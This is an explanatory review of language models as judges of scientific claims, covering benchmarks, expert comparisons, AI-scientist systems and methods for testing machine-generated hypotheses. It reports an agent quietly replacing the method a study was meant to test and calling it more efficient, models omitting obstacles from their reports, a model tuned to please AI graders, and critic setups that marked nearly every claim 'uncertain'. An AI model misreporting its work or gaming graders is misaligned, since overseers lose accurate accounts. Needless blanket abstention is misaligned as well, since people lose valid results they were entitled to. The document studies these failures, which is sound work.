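The literature search could not have found Mestre's drafts, but asking experts might have turned something up. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "Many of us know about these systems." He may have meant the whole arrangement or only the enzyme, which was already in print. Asking one expert may not be enough, though. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, read the paper for Anthropic and called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

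### A new pattern with no known function

Other biologists objected that, even if the pattern was new, it wasn't yet much of a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington. He argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does.

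Nobody knows what ART does. The array is clearly active, since it produces distinct short RNAs, which made up as much as 8% of one phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the team has not shown that the enzyme works or that it acts on those RNAs, and there is no evidence that ART edits genes.

A novelty check can't settle Harrington's objection, which is about importance. The narrower claim, that this array sits next to this enzyme, can be new and correct even if the function of that arrangement is unknown. The history of CRISPR supports both sides. The repeats that researchers reported in 1987 turned out to be very important, but no experiment showed that the system defends bacteria against viruses until 2007.

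Because ART's function is unknown, the claim that it is new is weaker in one respect. A search can compare only sequences and layout, and two systems that differ in these may still do the same job in the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged that a Stanford team had earlier found a system similar to ART in some ways. It will be hard to judge how different the two systems are until someone works out what ART does.

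## Language models as judges of scientific claims

Developers often ask a language model to judge questions that a literature search cannot answer, such as how important a finding is, whether a planned experiment is well designed, or which of 50 untested hypotheses a laboratory should test. The model reads the claim and returns a verdict. Because the verdict is an opinion, most studies of model judges measure how often the models agree with experts, who may also be wrong.

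### Four ways to set up a judge

The simplest judge scores each claim against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the experiment has a proper control. The rubric provides its author's standards for good work, but no facts about the claim. For example, if the judge lacks the information that a drug failed in trials, the rubric won't supply it.

Rubric scores are hard to use if the judge gives almost everything a 7 out of 10. A pairwise tournament avoids this by asking which of two claims is better, many times over. *TastyBench*, a test of whether models can pick out influential papers, converts the answers into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of two papers, then

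$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a paper rated 200 points higher should win about 76% of its comparisons. The judge compared summaries of 38 machine-learning papers, and the reference ranking was how fast each paper had gathered citations. Frontier models did badly, though the creators of *TastyBench* suspect that citations are a flawed measure of quality. A tournament puts claims on a common scale but adds no evidence about any of them, and one claim will come top even if all of them are false.

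In a debate, one agent argues for a claim, another argues against it, and a judge reads the exchange. This helps if either agent finds a paper or a calculation that the judge would have missed. If all three are copies of one model with the same false belief, probably none of them will challenge it.

A critic can also be part of the generating system and send drafts back for revision. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, distinguishes self-correction, critique by other agents, human oversight and checks with tools such as simulators. Self-correction and critique by other agents add no information from outside the models unless the agents can search or run something. *AIGS* (2024) describes an early system with an agent dedicated to refuting the system's findings. Human raters gave that agent's work 1.80 out of 2 for importance but 0.95 for correctness, while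 published conference papers scored 2.00 on both.

Adding judges doesn't help much if they share errors. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a pipeline that shortlisted research ideas using four different reviewer prompts, one of them a tournament. All four ran on Claude Opus 4.1, and only one could search the web, so they relied on a single model's knowledge and shared its blind spots. Using models from several companies is only a partial remedy, because the best models' errors were strongly correlated in the tests by Hossain and colleagues.

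### Judging an experiment before anyone runs it

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a badly designed study from its plan. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed on how sound the methods were. A language model then extracted the hypothesis and the experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. This produced 641 proposals with high soundness ratings and 458 with low ones.

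Twelve models judged every proposal twice, once with a standard prompt and once with strict instructions to reject anything not clearly strong. The last column below gives the factor by which an approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound.

| Judge and prompt | Sound, approved | Unsound, approved | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models, standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 1.2 |
| Average of 12 models, strict | 36.2% | 19.9% | 1.8 |
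| GPT-5.4, standard | 74.6% | 35.4% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0% | 0% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 97.2% | 71.8% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 66.4% | 27.8% | 2.4 |

With the standard prompt, 63% of the proposals an average model approves are sound, compared with 58% of all proposals, so its approval is hardly useful. The strict prompt mostly reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. It improved Opus 4.6 but made GPT-5.4, the best judge under the standard prompt, reject everything. A model's error rate with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to its error rate with another.

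The ICLR reviewers had seen the results, so they may have rated some plans as sound partly because they worked. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. Under the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals these experts considered unsound, compared with 65.3% of those classed as unsound based on the reviewers' ratings. Only one expert judged each proposal, so the study could not measure how often experts would agree.

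ScholarEval, a system that retrieves related papers before scoring an idea, was still lenient. It approved nearly everything at moderate thresholds and 65.7% of unsound proposals at a high one. Within one family of open models, the share of unsound proposals rejected fell from 31% to 19% as the models grew from 2 to 35 billion parameters.

The models do detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiment no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%.

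### Automated ratings and 5,259 scientists

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with experts. The team invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the open questions in those preprints. Of the 6,749 who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each set covers a hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to pursue it.

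Three models then rated hypotheses using the same instructions and the same scale of 1 to 9. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension, so they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The best of the three could search the web, so some of its advantage may come from information the others lacked. The main problem was that the models placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

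The judges also scored machine-written ideas higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the authors' own. Bao and colleagues see no expert evidence for such a gap. But the scientists rated only machine-written hypotheses, and knew they were machine-written, so the survey can't show that the judges were wrong.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) suggests why such a preference could be misplaced. In blinded expert review, AI-written proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a judge that responds to good writing would overrate them.

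Pairwise comparison helped a little. The judges agreed with the scientists on 53% to 61% of pairs, but their preferences changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question in a logically equivalent way.

### TASTE and the limits of expert agreement

Experts can disagree so much that a language model judge has little consensus to match. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

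Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept only comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the researcher's preference 77% of the time. Because these are relatively clear cases, the figure does not measure agreement on research judgements in general.

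The best model in the August test, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Fable's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning. It reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the more direct answer, against the rubric's instructions. Hiding the question improved accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Changing the order of two proposals also shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 points.

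Newer models have not closed the gap. In Sarah Wang's rerun, published in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking of models is unreliable. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion.

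A judge that matched experts perfectly would also copy their mistakes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a more direct test that OpenAI has tried. Seven academics supplied 21 experimental results not yet shared publicly, and the model has to estimate the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis. The ground truth is a laboratory result that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. But with only 21 results, a judge that is right 70% of the time could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90%.

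### Finding errors that are known to exist

Published mistakes provide another kind of ground truth. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced SPOT in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. It is a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model of the time found only about 21% of them. Son, Hong and colleagues also report that models rarely found the same error again across eight runs, and that even the strongest made mistakes resembling a student's misunderstandings.

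Refuting a plausible wrong answer can be harder for language models than producing a correct one, contrary to a common assumption. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, 2025) tested whether agents could find inputs that made incorrect solutions to programming problems fail. The best agents managed this for fewer than 9% of the solutions, although ratings suggested that one of them could solve up to 48% of the problems from scratch.

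Both results are more than a year old, and models have become much better at mathematics since then. Liu's proof-checking agent found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, which suggests that models have also become much better at finding errors. But this result can't be compared with those on SPOT, because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in the preprints, so we don't know what share the agent missed.

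### Critics that answer "uncertain"

Adding critics is the obvious response to a lenient judge. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark, tested whether this lowers the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are incorrect. It covered five models and three tasks: checking biomedical claims, analysing synthetic statistical experiments and assessing novelty.

Adding critics made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o too cautious. They answered "uncertain" where a verdict might have been wrong, and as a result many true claims did not pass. In many conditions no claims passed, so the false discovery rate could not be calculated.

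Even when the false discovery rate is defined, it can mislead unless it is reported with the share of true claims that pass. Suppose that 50 of 100 claims are true. A judge working alone passes 40 true claims and 20 false ones, a false discovery rate of 33%. With critics, it passes one true claim and marks the other 99 "uncertain", which lowers the rate to zero but loses 49 of the 50 true claims. Statisticians often define the rate as zero when nothing passes, and by that convention a filter that never passes anything is perfect.

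An "uncertain" verdict does less damage if the pipeline then sends the claim to a statistical test or an experiment. If the pipeline drops a true claim instead, the verdict becomes a false negative.

By contrast, GPT-5.4 passed nearly every claim, with a false discovery rate of 0.75. When a judge passes almost everything, that rate is close to the share of false claims in the test, so it depends as much on the choice of claims as on the model. In SoundnessBench, the same model approved fewer unsound proposals than any other model under the standard prompt. How lenient a model is seems to depend on the task and the set-up, so anyone who builds such a pipeline has to measure the model's errors within it.

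Repeatedly prompting a model to refine its own work raised the false discovery rate for all five models. One plausible reason is that, without new evidence, a model's revisions can address the flaws it identified only by making the claim sound better.

### Reading success into failed runs

Agents have to judge their own results at every step, and in documented cases they have judged them too favourably. Trehan and Chopra tried to turn four machine-learning ideas into finished papers, using six agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude models writing the code. Three attempts failed.

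One study was meant to combine a learned model of an environment with a particular method of searching through possible actions. The run hit its time limit after 1% of the training steps. The coding agent then replaced the search method with a simpler standard one and described the change as more efficient, although the search method was the point of the study. Elsewhere, agents tested a hypothesis even though the baseline performed 95% below its established level, which made the comparison meaningless.

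The agent that evaluated results often missed such failures. Trehan and Chopra attributed this to its reading the coding agent's summary reports instead of the raw logs, which gave it the same optimistic account it was supposed to check. They propose that evaluators work from raw outputs and statistics.

The fourth attempt became a paper at a 2025 conference for AI-written research, but only after a person noticed degenerate output that the agents had not flagged. Drafts from the pipeline also tended to include exaggerated claims, such as "the first ever paper". The human reviewer and two of the three AI reviewers gave the submission a borderline score of 4, while the third AI reviewer gave it a 6 and found no significant weaknesses. The human reviewer pointed out that most of the comparisons were with simple baselines.

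These are four attempts with models from 2025, so they show how such failures happen but not how often. The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A judge that reads only the agent's report cannot detect the omission.

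### The case for model judges

Model judges can still be worth using, because a model can read a proposal in seconds, while testing one can take a laboratory months. In the worked example, 20 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true. If a judge separated true from false hypotheses as well as Claude Opus 4.6 with the strict prompt separated sound from unsound plans, it would pass about 13 true hypotheses and 272 false ones. A laboratory would then test about 21 candidates for each true one, compared with 50 without the judge. The judge would also reject a third of the true hypotheses, which may be acceptable if the laboratory could never have tested all 1,000 anyway.

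Judges are even more useful for catching gross errors. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of sound plans and 1% of plans with a planted mismatch. For errors this blatant, an approval therefore multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by 77, compared with 18 for the hypothetical filter. A pipeline could use a judge to remove plans that cannot work and other filters to make finer distinctions.

Human review is also less reliable than it may seem. Bao and colleagues examined 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

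Training on expert labels improves on this. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. The model learns a score $s$ for each hypothesis such that

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

which is the Elo formula in different units. On pairs held back from training, the biology version predicted which hypothesis the scientist considered more novel 69% of the time, more feasible 62% and more probable 67%. The best general-purpose reward model, a model trained to predict human preferences, scored between 49% and 55%.

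An accuracy of 67% on pairs is more useful than it sounds. If the model's scores and the scientists' ratings both follow normal distributions with correlation $\rho$, the accuracy is $\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\rho$, so 67% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.51. Scientists would then rate the model's top 100 of 1,000 hypotheses, on average, about 0.9 standard deviations above the mean.

The comparison with reviewers is loose because reviewers judged whole papers by other people, while the scientists rated ideas based on their own work. A more serious limitation is that the model predicts which hypothesis a scientist finds probable, and nobody has checked which hypotheses are true. The scientists rated ideas as more probable when they resembled their own. A judge trained on their ratings could learn that preference and reject correct but unfamiliar ideas.

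The model's accuracy also applies only to hypotheses that nobody wrote to score well with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. That is one commentator's impression, but it fits the experiments in which training against a flawed verifier amplified the verifier's errors. Anyone who uses a trained judge to select hypotheses should therefore keep sending the winners and a random sample of the rejects to experts or to an experiment.

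## Claims that no automated test can settle

Settling many machine-generated claims would take an experiment that nobody can run, or that nobody can run soon, for reasons that vary from claim to claim.

Some tests are too slow or costly to run on every prediction. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Other researchers had independently made 736 of them by the time GNoME's predictions were published, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, reported 58 attempts in 17 days. At that pace, it would need almost 1,800 years to try all 2.2 million.

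In other cases nobody can intervene on the system. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system of the same name that, given a dataset and a research question, spends up to 12 hours analysing data and reading papers. One dataset held protein measurements from the neurons of ten people with Alzheimer's disease, ordered by how much tau protein had built up in them. Kosmos found that the proteins that form the mesh around cells start to decline at 0.58 on this scale, just after neurons become tau-positive at about 0.5. This order suggests that tau causes the mesh to fail. But each neuron was measured once, after death, and nobody can remove the tau from those brains to see what would have happened. Experiments on mice or cultured neurons can test only the related claim that tau has this effect there.

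A claim can also concern the mechanism behind undisputed data. Kosmos compared the brains of cooled and warm mice and found that the cooled brains had fewer nucleotide building blocks and more finished nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA). It concluded that a cooled brain recycles old building blocks instead of making nucleotides from scratch. The scientists who collected the data had reached the same conclusion. But the amount of a chemical can rise because cells make more of it or because they use less, and the dataset contains only amounts. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the data cannot rule out new synthesis.

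Some hypotheses predict outcomes that take years to observe. Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, proposed treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness, with the glaucoma drug ripasudil. Testing the drug on cells takes hours, but finding out whether it preserves sight would take years of trials.

Finally, no measurement can settle whether a finding is important. Kosmos found that certain solar cells deliver less current when the air contains more solvent vapour during manufacture, and researchers confirmed this. Whether it matters depends on what makers of solar cells need. The importance of the enzyme system that Claude agents found likewise depends on more than its novelty.

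### What happened in the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0 that propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, tested some of its ideas on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and on liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, gave their system only the name of an eye disease. The system proposed helping retinal cells to swallow debris and suggested drugs that might do so.

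| Test | Who chose the candidates | Number tested | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs with some earlier evidence | Oncologists, from the system's top 30 | 5 | Non-leukaemia cells | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | Experts, from the system's ranking | 3 | Non-leukaemia cells | 1 inhibited several leukaemia cell lines |
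| Co-Scientist, targets for liver fibrosis | Experts, from the top-ranked hypotheses | 3 | Check for toxicity | Drugs against 2 reduced fibrosis in miniature livers |
| Robin, first round | The team, taking the top 5 of 30 ranked by a language model | 5 | Solvent without a drug | Y-27632 increased uptake |
| Robin, second round | The team, from Robin's new proposals | 10 | Solvent without a drug | Ripasudil increased uptake more than Y-27632 |

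People took part in every selection, so the success rates measure the system and the experts together. The samples are also small, and one success in three is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 79%. Estimating how much Co-Scientist's ranking contributed would require another control, such as testing five drugs picked at random from the 2,300 it searched.

KIRA6 was the active drug without earlier evidence. It halved the growth of the control cells at 180 nanomolar and that of one leukaemia line, KG-1a, at 10. Gottweis and colleagues describe this 18-fold difference as a potential window for treatment. But halving growth took 144 nanomolar in the NOMO-1 line, 870 in HL-60 and 1,750 in MOLM-13. A dose high enough to affect HL-60 or MOLM-13 would therefore slow the growth of the control cells even more.

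Even a strong result in cells may not carry over to patients. Binimetinib, one of the three successful drugs with earlier evidence, worked in cells at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. But in an earlier clinical trial, it had been of limited use on its own in patients with a particular mutation who had already had many treatments. Co-Scientist first suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but later recommended it for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group that overlaps with the one in the trial.

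Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells the drugs mostly reinforced each other, but in KG-1a cells some worked against each other.

Another of Co-Scientist's successes needed no new experiment. Researchers had discovered, but not published, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and they asked the system to explain it. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the pieces use the tails of different viruses. The system could not have looked up this answer, but the people who chose the question already knew it.

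Robin's result depends on who analyses the data. Its data agent found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues note that scientists, and separate runs of the agent, make different choices about which cells to count. The team also used fluorescent beads instead of the fragments of light-sensing cells that Robin had suggested, because beads were available. The experiment therefore confirms that ripasudil makes cultured retinal cells take up more beads. It does not show how large the effect is, whether the cells also take up more of the natural fragments, or whether this would slow the disease.

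The literature search behind Robin's first proposal had found a paper reporting that Y-27632 improves uptake in cells from human donors. Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, one of Robin's creators says that critics called the idea obvious in retrospect. The creators reply that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed such drugs for the dry form of the disease.

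FutureHouse's own account, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives ten drugs for the first round instead of five. According to a May 2026 update, the version published in Nature includes tests in primary human retinal stem cells and adds a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm and has never been given to humans. Nature Asia (2026) reports that such treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

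*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes a later project that, like Robin's, ran over several rounds of laboratory tests. Agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a target molecule. Tests against several targets at once showed that many designs had become unspecific, because they contained patterns that bind to almost anything. The agents traced the problem in the sequencing data and switched to other families of structures, which restored selectivity. If the tests had measured only binding to the intended target, the unspecific designs would have looked like successes.

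Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, connected Co-Scientist to a semi-automated reactor to make MXenes, a class of very thin layered materials. Co-Scientist designed a safe route, and the reactor produced a layered material with key structural similarities to the target. As the A-Lab dispute showed, a similar structure does not prove that the reactor made the intended compound.

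### How accurate Kosmos reports are

Most machine-written claims are never tested in a laboratory, so readers need to know how far to trust a report by itself. Mitchener and colleagues asked scientists to mark 102 statements from three Kosmos reports as supported or refuted, without showing them the code or papers Kosmos had cited.

| Type of statement | What the scientist did | Supported |
|---|---|---|
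| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis independently | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Synthesis | Judged whether the inference was reasonable, taking the context as correct | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All | | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

The counts are inferred from the published percentages. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true percentage for that type could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but the difference between synthesis and data analysis is probably not due to chance.

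Synthesis fares worst partly because nothing in the system checks the step from results to meaning. By contrast, a bug in an analysis may crash the code or produce numbers that look wrong, and a literature statement can be compared with a paper. Mitchener and colleagues also blame Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and their evaluators noticed that it overstates its claims.

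One refuted statement shows both problems. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of a group of membrane fats in cooled mice and 30.0% in warm ones. Kosmos interpreted this as an adaptation to cold that could help preserve the membranes. The evaluator doubted that such a small change would matter, and noted that untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%. "Refuted" here means that the inference was unreasonable on the evidence given, not that the claim is known to be false.

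The 57.9% is also generous, because the evaluators had to assume that the underlying results were correct. Suppose a conclusion rests on one data statement and one literature statement, and errors are independent. The chance that both are right and the inference is reasonable is

$$0.855\times0.821\times0.579\approx0.41$$

A Kosmos run typically produces three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each. If 79.4% of the claims are accurate, about 15 to 21 are wrong, and Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably find them.

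### Registering the prediction first

Bisht and colleagues propose that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test. A pipeline could register each hypothesis with a single automatic request, so skipping this step would have to be deliberate. The repository would also preserve failed hypotheses, which journals rarely publish, so that later models could learn from them.

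A registered prediction is useful only if it specifies a result that would count as failure. Suppose the registered prediction had been that KIRA6 would halve the growth of all four leukaemia lines at less than half the concentration needed for the control cells. The limit would have been 90 nanomolar, and the prediction would have failed because only KG-1a met it. If the prediction had been for "at least one line", the same data would have counted as a success. Without a registered entry, readers cannot tell which prediction came first.

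A repository also shows how many hypotheses a system tried, and readers need that number to correct for the selection of the best result. However, someone can still run the test privately and register the prediction afterwards.

### Choosing the experiment that separates the rivals

When tests are expensive, an agent should choose the one whose result would differ most between the competing explanations. Bisht and colleagues recommend choosing by expected information gain, which is how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is right:

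$$I=H(\text{result})-\sum_i P(h_i)\,H(\text{result}\mid h_i),\qquad H=-\sum_r p_r\log_2 p_r$$

$H$ measures in bits how unpredictable a result is. An experiment is informative if its result is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the right hypothesis.

For the cooled mice, suppose that recycling and new synthesis are equally likely explanations. Researchers could measure nucleotide levels again in more mice, or they could inject building blocks with a detectable label and see whether more of the label ends up in finished nucleotides. The probabilities below are invented for the example.

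| | Measure levels again | Follow labelled building blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an increase if the brain recycles | 95% | 85% |
| Chance of an increase if it makes new nucleotides | 90% | 15% |
| Expected information | 0.007 bits | 0.39 bits |
| Probability of recycling after an increase | 51% | 85% |

The labelling experiment gives about 59 times as much information as measuring levels again, so it would be the better choice even if it cost ten times as much. Another measurement of levels would almost certainly fit recycling, but it would fit new synthesis nearly as well. It would take about 32 independent results of that kind to provide as much evidence as one positive labelling result.

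The calculation covers only the listed hypotheses. If nucleotides pile up because a cold brain uses them more slowly, labelled ones would pile up too, and the agent would wrongly attribute the buildup to recycling. Adam, the robot scientist, made this kind of mistake about a yeast gene because the right explanation was missing from its model.

Information is not the only consideration. *AIMBio-Mat* (2026), a design for a platform for materials and medical research, recommends the next experiment by

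$$x_{t+1}\in\arg\max_{x\in\Omega_t}a_t(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{allowed}}\cap\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $\Omega_t$ is the set of feasible experiments and $a_t$ scores each one, for example by expected information per unit of cost. The other two sets exclude experiments that break access rules or safety limits. A person can accept the recommendation, override it or ask for more evidence, and the platform records the decision.

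### Tracing, labelling and abstaining

Every statement in a Kosmos report links to a paper or to the code that produced it, which makes errors easier to find. In one refuted statement, the agent had apparently mixed up values from different mice, turning a weak correlation into a very strong one, and anyone could look for the mistake in the code. Links help less with synthesis, because they lead to the results behind a conclusion, and the weak point is usually the inference from those results to the conclusion. A better record would list each conclusion's premises and the reasoning that is supposed to connect them to it.

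Labels can show how well each statement has been tested. Ding and colleagues rank checks in eight tiers. Formal proof is at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. Human judgement, weak signals and a model's own opinion are at the bottom.

A single discovery can need several labels. Kosmos used genetic data to argue that SOD2, an antioxidant enzyme, protects the heart from scarring.

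| Claim | Strongest check so far |
|---|---|
| Gene variants that raise SOD2 in the blood go with fewer signs of scarring | People repeated the analysis and found an effect of similar size |
| The SOD2 itself protects the heart | A statistical argument that assumes the variants affect the heart only through SOD2 |
| One variant works by disrupting the binding site of a small regulatory RNA | None, and prediction databases show no such site at that position |

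A single label for the whole discovery would make the binding site seem as credible as the repeated analysis. Laboratory tests of the proposed mechanisms were under way when Mitchener and colleagues published.

A system can also abstain, meaning that it reports a claim as unresolved. Whether it should do so depends on the cost of being wrong. If passing a wrong claim does $c$ times as much harm as passing a right one does good, a claim with probability $p$ of being right is worth passing only if

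$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If $c$ is 4, the threshold is 80%. Kosmos's data and literature statements would pass on average, but its synthesis statements would not. Withholding all 19 synthesis statements would raise the sample's accuracy from 79% to 84%, but it would also remove 11 reasonable conclusions, probably including some of the most interesting ones. It would be more useful to print them as unresolved and name the experiment that could settle each one. No experiment can settle a claim of importance, so the system should leave that decision to people.

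### Whether agents can close the loop

Bisht and colleagues argue that current agents are useful collaborators but are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. In their view, larger models and better tools will not fix this, because the causes lie in how developers train and use the models:

- AI draws research towards problems that are easy to measure, and people still choose the problems.
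- Published papers leave out failed experiments and the practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down.
- Training on human preferences pushes models towards familiar ideas.
- Most benchmarks reward single answers, and physical results rarely feed back into the models.

In a test for familiar ideas, 12 models from four companies proposed new hypotheses based on 102 papers in materials science and biology. On the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between answers from the same model and 0.64 between answers from different companies' models. Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of one model raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. This is good evidence that consulting more models adds little variety. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since the experiment did not compare models before and after preference training. The experiment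 also did not compare models with people.

In a study of more than 25,000 agent runs, agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases. When a claim needs several rounds of experiments, an agent that ignores a negative result will keep testing variations of the same wrong idea.

Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, are more optimistic, though they accept that the evidence for a working loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. They note that AI has made rapid progress in mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no effort. Biomedicine needs agents that can work for days to months and learn from rare, late and noisy results. In their programme, AI keeps reviewing hypotheses as results come in and records which hypothesis led to each result,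 while scientists choose which experiments to run.

The two groups agree on a lot, including that agents should keep a lasting record of their beliefs and update it after each experiment. Because Zitnik and colleagues leave the choice of experiments to scientists, their programme can go ahead even if models remain poor at judging importance. The groups disagree mainly about how much has to change before agents can learn from experiments. Bisht and colleagues say that current systems have no mechanism for feeding physical results back into the models behind their predictions. That seems too strong for whole agent systems, since Robin used its first results to propose ripasudil and the aptamer agents changed course after a failure. But these are a few successes reported by the systems' own developers. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems, most of them for computing research, and the only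 one with an externally validated loop predates agents based on large language models.

Aptamer experiments are quick enough to test directly whether an agent learns from its results. Two copies of the agent could run campaigns with the same budget, one receiving its real results and the other receiving results shuffled among its designs. If the agent learns, the copy with real results should produce better aptamers in later rounds.
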